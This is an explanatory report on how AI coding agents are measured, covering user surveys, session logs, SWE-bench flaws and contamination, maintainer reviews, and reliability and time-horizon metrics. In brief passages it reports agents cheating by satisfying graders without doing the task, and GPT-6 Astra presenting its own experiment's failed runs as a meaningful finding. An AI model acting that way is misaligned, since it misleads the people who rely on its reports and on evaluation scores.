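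A year later, in August and September 2026, Ververs and colleagues surveyed 171 users of coding agents about who should do each of 19 tasks. The table shows seven of those tasks.

| Task | Mainly or only the human | About equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
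| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Writing code and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

The clearest changes since 2025 are in judging which information matters and in splitting up the work. The four early adopters had kept both tasks for themselves, but by 2026 the average answer for both was close to "about equally". Some of that change may come from comparing four bloggers with a broader group. The respondents were not a representative sample, since they came through the researchers' contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. Their answers were also about who *should* do the work, which may differ from who does it in practice.

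Ververs and colleagues think that how much autonomy to grant an agent matters less than whether it acts on a prompt as the developer meant it and whether the developer understands the resulting code. Their survey supports them on one point, that the right amount of supervision depends on the task. About a third of agent users preferred to work closely with the agent throughout a familiar task with an easily checked result, compared with 78% for an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements. Average turn lengths and approval rates don't separate these situations.

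Users who let an agent write all the code do not necessarily give up control. In 41% of Baumann and colleagues' sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and the share of such sessions grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Baumann and colleagues call these sessions vibe coding, but their definition depends only on who wrote the code. Many users in these sessions were still checking what the agent did, since users pushed back about as often as in other sessions.

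### Expertise and success

In its June study, Anthropic also examined which sessions succeeded. A model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, regardless of the user's job. For example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert at a bookkeeping script task if they can state exactly which rules the script must enforce.

Under the strictest measure, "verified success", a session counted only if the model rated it as having achieved its goal and found at least one firm sign of this, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, and users with intermediate or higher expertise in 28% to 33%. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for the intermediate and higher groups. These comparisons adjust for the type of work,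 its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software-related job.

On both measures, most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Training as a programmer seemed to matter less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

Part of the link between expertise and verified success comes from how the two were measured. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, and one sign of success was that tests had passed, so a user who asks for tests can score higher on both. Partial success depends less on such signs and shows the same pattern, so the link is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

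Each prompt from an expert also led to more actions, about 12 compared with five for novices. Much of this 140% gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale added about 9% more actions, or about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert.

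None of these figures gives a usable success rate for agents. About 30% of sessions had verified success, but the other 70% did not necessarily fail, since a session can go well without leaving a test, a commit or thanks from the user. The figure of about 90% for at least partial success includes work that someone still had to finish. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code.

### Discarded code and abandoned sessions

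Baumann and colleagues also tracked whether the code from agent sessions was committed. In the September 2026 release of their data, 59% of the lines that agents produced ended up in a commit. Developers deleted most of the rest. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the code had not reappeared in any form. In the April release, 44% of agents' lines had reached a commit. Agents may have improved between the two releases, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

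Even the 59% is probably too high for agent use in general, because Entire.io publishes a session's log only when the developer commits something. Sessions in which the developer gives up and throws everything away are therefore missing from the data. A model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculated that this average would fall to 66 if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and scored zero, and to 51 if 30% had. The true share of abandoned sessions is unknown.

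A vendor's logs have the advantage of including sessions that never led to a commit. Anthropic found that, among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended without even partial success and without a line of code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. But this measure misses a developer who lets the agent write 500 lines, then decides they are useless and deletes them the next morning. A session that stops is also hard to interpret, because the user may have what they need or may have given up.

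### Estimating time saved from transcripts

In February 2026, a researcher at METR tried to use logs to estimate how much time agents save. The analysis covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January, all from seven of METR's technical staff. For each person and day, it calculates

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI.

A language model read a shortened transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful part of the work without AI. It was told to ignore failed attempts, requests the user had dropped and time spent setting up the agent.

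The researcher estimated the time spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each one in which the user typed at least one message. Someone who wrote to one agent at 10:02, to another at 10:07 and to the first again at 10:41 would be counted as having spent 20 minutes. If the model estimated that the work would have taken an hour without AI, the factor would be 3. This method counts a message that took one minute to write as ten minutes of work, and leaves out a quarter of an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing.

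The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, so the assisted tasks took 33% to 92% less time. The author calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on the productivity gain and believes the true gain is substantially smaller.

One reason is that people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. The author looked at eight pull requests by one colleague and found that the equivalent of three and a half would not have existed without AI. This extra work made up about 47% of the time all the work would supposedly have taken by hand. An optional tool that would have taken a day to write may be worth much less than a day's work, so the gain in value is smaller than the factor implies.

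The transcripts also leave out everything people did without Claude Code, including tasks they thought it would do badly. The author gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours, so the overall speedup is a factor of 2.5. The coding takes 75% less time, but the whole day's work takes only 60% less.

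The model's estimates were probably also too high. They were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates by METR staff, but usually on the high side. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It processed each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice when someone started again in a new session. METR's staff also do work they specialise in, which they would have finished faster than the generic engineer used as the basis for the model's estimates. When several of them estimated their own time savings for a few days, every answer was below the calculated figure.

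The bound is "soft" because the data could miss some gains. A person might save even more time on work other than coding, for example by using a chatbot, although the author thought this unlikely for these seven people.

The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, often kept over ten sessions open, and used Claude Code for about 11 hours on each active day. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents, and their factors ranged from about 2 to 6. The author suspects that running agents in parallel saves a lot of time, and that METR's earlier randomised trial may have understated the potential gain because developers worked on one task at a time. But seven people are too few to establish that parallel work was the cause, and the extra tasks people fit into a day this way may be less valuable.

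## Coding benchmarks and what a pass means

Usage logs cover real work, but they rarely show whether the agent's code was correct, and no two sessions are alike. A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and grades the results the same way. It produces a success rate, the share of attempts the grader counts as correct. AI companies quote these rates, which have risen quickly, when they release a model. Their usefulness to someone who wants working software depends on what the grader checks.

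### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, dates from 2023. Its tasks come from issues that developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the grading works and reproduces several tasks.

One of them comes from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Someone reported that Django's login function searched the database for a user even when nobody had supplied a username. A developer fixed this by adding two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. In the benchmark, the agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of Django's code from before the fix, and has to produce a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. It doesn't see the developer's fix or the tests used to judge the patch.

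The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. In the Django case, such a test could check that a login attempt without a username doesn't trigger a database search. The second set passes both before and after the human fix and is meant to catch patches that break something else, such as ordinary logins. The agent succeeds only if every test passes. Nobody reads the code, so the grader can accept a clumsy patch or reject a sound one.

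A success rate also depends on the harness around the model. The research institute Epoch AI describes how it tests models in *SWE-bench Verified*. The model works in a simple loop with a command line and file-editing tools. Epoch blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history so that the agent can't look up the human solution. In February 2026, Epoch improved the harness and the test environments and changed the limits on how much text a model could process. Scores rose significantly when it retested key models.

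Testers also use different sets of tasks, because some tasks fail to run on their machines. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Epoch uses 484. Epoch calculates that its omissions could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and probably by far less. The choice of harness is a bigger reason to be careful when comparing scores from different testers.

### The rise of SWE-bench Verified

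The first version of SWE-bench made models look worse than they were. Some issues were too vague to have one right answer, some tests checked details that nobody could have guessed, and other tests failed because of the version of Python on the machine. OpenAI hired software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each, and published 500 of them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company needed a reliable test partly because it used success at software tasks to judge how dangerous it might be for a model to act on its own.

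Other companies adopted the new version, and its scores became standard in announcements of new models. In early 2025 the leading models solved between 40% and 52% of the tasks. By August the best score was 74.9%. Progress then slowed, and by February 2026 the record was 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether models had reached the limit of their ability or something was wrong with the remaining tasks.

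### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that o3, its leading model of early 2025, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the tasks except these would score about 84%, so the record of 80.9% was close to the highest score that could be expected without cheating. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

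The most common fault was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails because the tests cannot start. OpenAI found this type of fault in 35.5% of the audited tasks.

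In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the issue did not ask for. In one case, a developer of sympy, a mathematics package, fixed three issues in one pull request. The benchmark's task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

These faults lower scores, whereas contamination raises them. A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data included its tasks or their solutions. SWE-bench is vulnerable because its issues and fixes are public and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of these, again from Django, required adding an option called `edit_only`, which the issue did not call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced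 an option of that name around version 4.1, and the model added one on that basis.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about every task, over 15 turns each, to see how much of the answer they would reveal. All three models reproduced the human fix or the exact wording of the issue for at least some tasks. Given a fragment of the issue about Django logins, GPT-5.2 wrote out the two missing lines. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for a different Django task when given only the task's ID.

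This is good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the answers, but much weaker evidence of how much that inflated their scores. OpenAI published striking examples but not the share of tasks affected, and a model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning might have solved the task anyway. The 31 near-impossible tasks give a rough idea of the size of the effect. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the record score had risen by about that much in the previous six months. Some of the successes on these tasks may have been good guesses.

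Contamination helps most on the tasks with unfair tests. In the pylint task, for example, a model that has memorised the fix can supply the function name that the issue leaves out. Once the best models solve nearly all the fair tasks, differences between their scores increasingly depend on what they have memorised. OpenAI gave this as its reason for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and urged other companies to stop too. It had a competitive interest, since a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 80.9%. But its evidence also pointed to contamination in its own model, and anyone can check the faulty tests.

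### Harder benchmarks and the scores in late 2026

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning method found some contamination there, but it was less frequent and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

Scores on Pro were much lower at first. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on Pro and 80.9% on Verified. Pro has different tasks, and a model can do worse on them simply because they are harder, so the gap is not enough to conclude, as the article does, that half of the model's apparent skill was "leakage".

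The low scores on Pro did not last. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 80.3%, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, while a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. About seven months after the release of Opus 4.5, the best models scored as high on Pro as they had on Verified when OpenAI stopped using it.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long jobs on the command line, is following the same course. In September 2026, MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, reported scores of about 58% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 56% for Claude Fable 5.1. Two months later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) described the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to separate them. The September scores are too low to fit that description, so either newer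 models had improved a great deal or the description was premature.

Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had an interest in calling other tests saturated, because they had just launched their own, GDPx. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including software engineering, chip design and finance, and they built it to be hard. The best model at its launch on 1 November, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. These two scores understate the models' ability, because safety filters sometimes stop both from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended).

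A model can lead overall without being the best at programming. Kan and colleagues call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, even though it came first on GDPx overall. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found the same pattern for its predecessor. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering.

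By late 2026, a top model's score could be anywhere from under 20% to over 80%, depending on the benchmark. The low scores come from tests designed to be too hard for current models, and the high ones from tests that models have had time to catch up with. Neither kind of score measures how much of a programmer's job an agent can do. Improvement over time on a single benchmark is more informative, but only until models score near the maximum. In a November review of METR's tests of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

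### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even perfect tests check only how code behaves. A project's maintainers also want code that is readable and follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often patches that pass SWE-bench Verified would satisfy maintainers.

METR recruited four active maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project. Two were from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (testing). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by agents using five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They either accepted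 each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

Of the agents' patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, and used the 31 to check that this was fair. Those 31 came from 27 tasks, and only one task had a failed patch that a maintainer would have accepted.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although all of them had originally been merged. Most of the rejected patches were nearly good enough, and the maintainers judged human patches to be, on average, about 90% of the way to being mergeable. Reviewers evidently disagree about the final details, and a fair comparison has to allow for that.

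METR therefore treated 68% as full marks. If the maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is

34% ÷ 68% = 50%.

The model's work is accepted half as often as human work that was good enough to merge. The adjustment favours the agents because it raises every model's score by nearly half.

Even so, the adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the success rates from the automated tests. The standard error was 2.7 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The result was similar under a looser standard that counted any patch maintainers judged to be more than 80% of the way there.

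Maintainers rejected some patches for code quality, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's style. More seriously, some patches broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem in the issue at all, even though they had passed every test. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not work. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

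It is less clear whether the gap was growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than success on the tests, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. In scikit-learn, if anything, the gap was shrinking.

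METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a pull request after reviewers comment on it. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. Other features of the study helped the agents. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally insist on, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. They also worked without the automatic checks that their projects usually run. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches.

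The study's age matters more for anyone choosing a tool today. Its newest model came out before the November 2025 releases that many developers describe as a turning point. The finding that code can pass tests without deserving a merge will probably last. But the 24-point gap was measured on agents from 2024 and 2025, and the improvement in quality from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is a reason to expect a smaller gap now.

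The result is consistent with the higher merge rates in public code, because the developers behind those pull requests could first ask the agent for corrections and could often merge the changes themselves.

### Epoch's test on its own work

SWE-bench tasks are small and well defined. Epoch AI has tried to find out how models handle the less tidy work that its own staff do. In a February 2026 article, Epoch researcher Anson Ho proposed that people regularly test AI on tasks from their own jobs. Ho tried this, and the agents failed every task.

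Epoch has since turned the idea into a regular test. In November, Hong (2026) published the latest round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of benchmarks.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Only some of this work is programming. Six slightly older models each received about as much background as a new employee would, along with their own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

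Epoch graded the models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it. The same work would therefore score 0% if Epoch graded only whether it was acceptable, instead of giving credit for each requirement met.

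The requirements the models met may also have been the easy ones, so 65% does not mean that they were two-thirds of the way to replacing anyone. They did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where a task called for judgement. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have caught the mistake, but someone who trusted the report would have accepted a false result.

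The test may make models look worse than they are. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps the test useful, but the score then leaves out some of the work agents have already taken over. The 100% standard is also demanding. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had merged, and an employee's work might not meet every requirement on Epoch's list either. The test also has only 11 tasks, all from one research institute, which is too few to support strong conclusions about other workplaces.

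### Why scores can be too high or too low

A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can grade, and such tasks are easier than most work in ways unrelated to coding. Every task in SWE-bench started as a written description of a problem that somebody later solved, with tests to check the solution. The agent doesn't have to find out what users want, decide whether a problem is worth solving or work out how to tell when it has succeeded. The changes are also small. The human patches in METR's sample altered about 17 lines on average, while the average was over 500 for the 18 harder tasks in an earlier METR comparison of tests with code review.

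Competition between AI companies pushes scores up further, which Hong and colleagues compare to a school drilling its pupils for one exam. Training a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark's raises its score more than it improves its other work, even if the training data contain none of the answers. Some agents also cheat by satisfying the grader without doing the task.

On the other hand, agents on benchmarks lack help they normally have. An agent on SWE-bench cannot ask what a vague issue means, and no developer corrects it as it works, as developers routinely do in ordinary use. Much of the code that METR's maintainers rejected for its style would presumably have needed only one more message from a developer to fix.

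Testers may also use a poor harness, as the jump in scores after Epoch's upgrade shows. Companies, by contrast, have an incentive to present their newest model in the most flattering setup. MindStudio complains that OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra did this on a reasoning test from ARC Prize, a non-profit. The chart put Astra's 99.9%, achieved with a special adapter, next to the scores of older models tested in less favourable conditions.

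Whether a benchmark score overstates or understates an agent's usefulness depends on how someone uses the agent. A company that wants an autonomous agent to fix bugs overnight should expect fewer usable changes than a SWE-bench score suggests, because the tests in METR's study passed a lot of code that maintainers would have sent back. A developer working with an interactive agent can explain what the issue left out and ask for a second version, and so may get good results on tasks the agent would fail alone. But the developer has to spend time reading and correcting the code, and no benchmark score includes that time.

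## Measuring reliability across repeated runs and longer tasks

Two agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently across repeated runs. This may not matter to a developer who checks every change and can ask for another attempt, but a company that has an autonomous agent repeat the same jobs every night needs to know how often they will fail and whether the same ones will fail each time.

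### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Researchers who run each task several times use two figures to describe the results. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. *pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench, is the probability that all *k* runs succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* in each independent run, then for that task

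pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of solving each task, while another always solves the same nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth.

| Agent | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always solves 90% of tasks, never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

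The first agent is better for someone who can recognise a good result, because a second or third attempt will nearly always produce one. The second is better for unattended work, because a company would know which jobs to give it after a trial run of each. The company couldn't use trial runs to predict when the first agent would fail.

Real agents fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent using GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If METR gave GPT-5 its usual six runs per task, pass@6 was about two-thirds and pass^6 about one-third. Trying again would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

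*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends reporting how often all *k* runs of a task succeed, because an average score measures what a system can do but not how dependably it does it. It also argues that a reliability figure applies only to a stated definition of failure, stated working conditions and the exact configuration tested. Whenever a developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool, the affected parts need new tests. Few users of coding agents can meet that standard, because vendors often update both models and harnesses.

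### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests for only one kind of unreliability. In February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues released *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, to which they later added newer models. The paper borrows a broader definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. It divides reliability into four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1.

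| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way | average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with small changes | success rate after the change ÷ success rate before it, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)² |
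| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how seriously | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of violations |

The consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the agent's runs on that task that succeed. The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. The agent with a 90% chance of solving each task would score 0.64, and the agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks would score 1. Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar actions in a similar order each time, and whether its cost and running time vary. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources.

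The outcome formula can give an agent a lower consistency score when the agent becomes more useful. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it in half its runs, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. The formula can therefore account for some of any gap between progress in success rates and progress in consistency.

Robustness covers three kinds of change: faults such as a tool that times out, differences in the environment such as a renamed data field, and reworded instructions with the same meaning. If rewording the instructions lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 72%, its score for that kind of change is 0.9 (72/80).

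For predictability, the agent rates its own confidence, *c*, after finishing a task, and *y* is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that always reports 90% confidence and succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.91. Its confidence is well *calibrated*, which means it matches the success rate on average, but it doesn't help the user find the 10% of tasks that failed. Rabanser and colleagues also measure *discrimination*, which is how often a successful task received a higher confidence rating than a failed one.

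The safety score counts a minor violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three scores to get overall reliability. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### Reliability has improved more slowly than success rates

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In the τ-bench tasks, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because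 other researchers had found errors in the rest.

Each agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The agents then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with tool faults inserted at a rate of 20%, and with changes to the data format. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

Over the two years of releases, overall reliability improved only a little while success rates rose considerably. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a large model has more ways to approach a problem.

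Other aspects of reliability improved more. Recent models estimated their overall chances of success much better, and the most capable ones broke far fewer rules. Most agents also coped well with faulty tools and changed data formats. They had more trouble with reworded instructions, although the latest models did modestly better. Discrimination, the ability of an agent to tell its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models had become worse at it. A user who relied on an agent's confidence to decide what to check could therefore miss many mistakes.

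The finding that consistency lagged is less certain than the overall pattern. The researchers set the models' *temperature*, which controls how random the output is, to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, don't offer that setting, so the researchers used the providers' defaults. This may make newer models look less consistent than older ones. It probably doesn't fully explain the lag, because reasoning models were generally more reliable than comparable models without reasoning.

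Neither benchmark tests programming. A coding agent can often find its mistakes by running tests, whereas an agent that refunds the wrong amount may get no sign of the error. The study also used one harness per benchmark and included none of the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models, so it doesn't establish how consistent the coding agents of late 2026 are.

The results help explain why agents can be popular despite being unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became widely used despite their faults because a person could review the work before it took effect. An agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but few companies could let it work unsupervised.

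### How METR calculates a time horizon

τ-bench and GAIA test whether an agent's results hold up when someone repeats a task or changes it slightly. METR's *time horizon* measures how success falls as tasks get longer. It is the length of task at which an agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

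METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can grade, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them, and takes the geometric mean of how long those who succeed take. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time.

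A simplified version of the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 × log₂(*h*/*t*))),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the 50% horizon. The number 0.6 determines how quickly success declines each time the task doubles in length. It is chosen here for illustration, and so is a 50% horizon of eight hours, which gives these results:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
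| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is about 1.6 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the other two.

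An agent with an eight-hour horizon may still be unable to do an employee's daily work. METR's human testers come to each task with little background, as a new hire or freelancer would, and someone who knew the project might finish much sooner. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Why long horizons have become hard to measure

The horizons of the best models have grown quickly. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days on the old set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five hours for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier.

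The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculations had taken people eight hours or less. When an agent solves most of the tasks, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is near or beyond the longest ones, so small differences in the results change the estimate a lot. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

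Longer tasks are an obvious remedy, but they are expensive because someone has to pay a skilled person, preferably several, to do each one and measure how long it takes. Cotra notes that METR has to guess the human times more often for its long tasks than for its short ones.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added some tasks that were much longer than the originals and others that were more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times as long each year. In January, Cotra had forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

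The same models did badly on tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that AI companies can train models by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. This kind of training is harder for decisions such as which research project to start, because the results may take months to appear.

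Independent analyses give stronger support to the upward trend than to any particular number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the calculation while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time as well.

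Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

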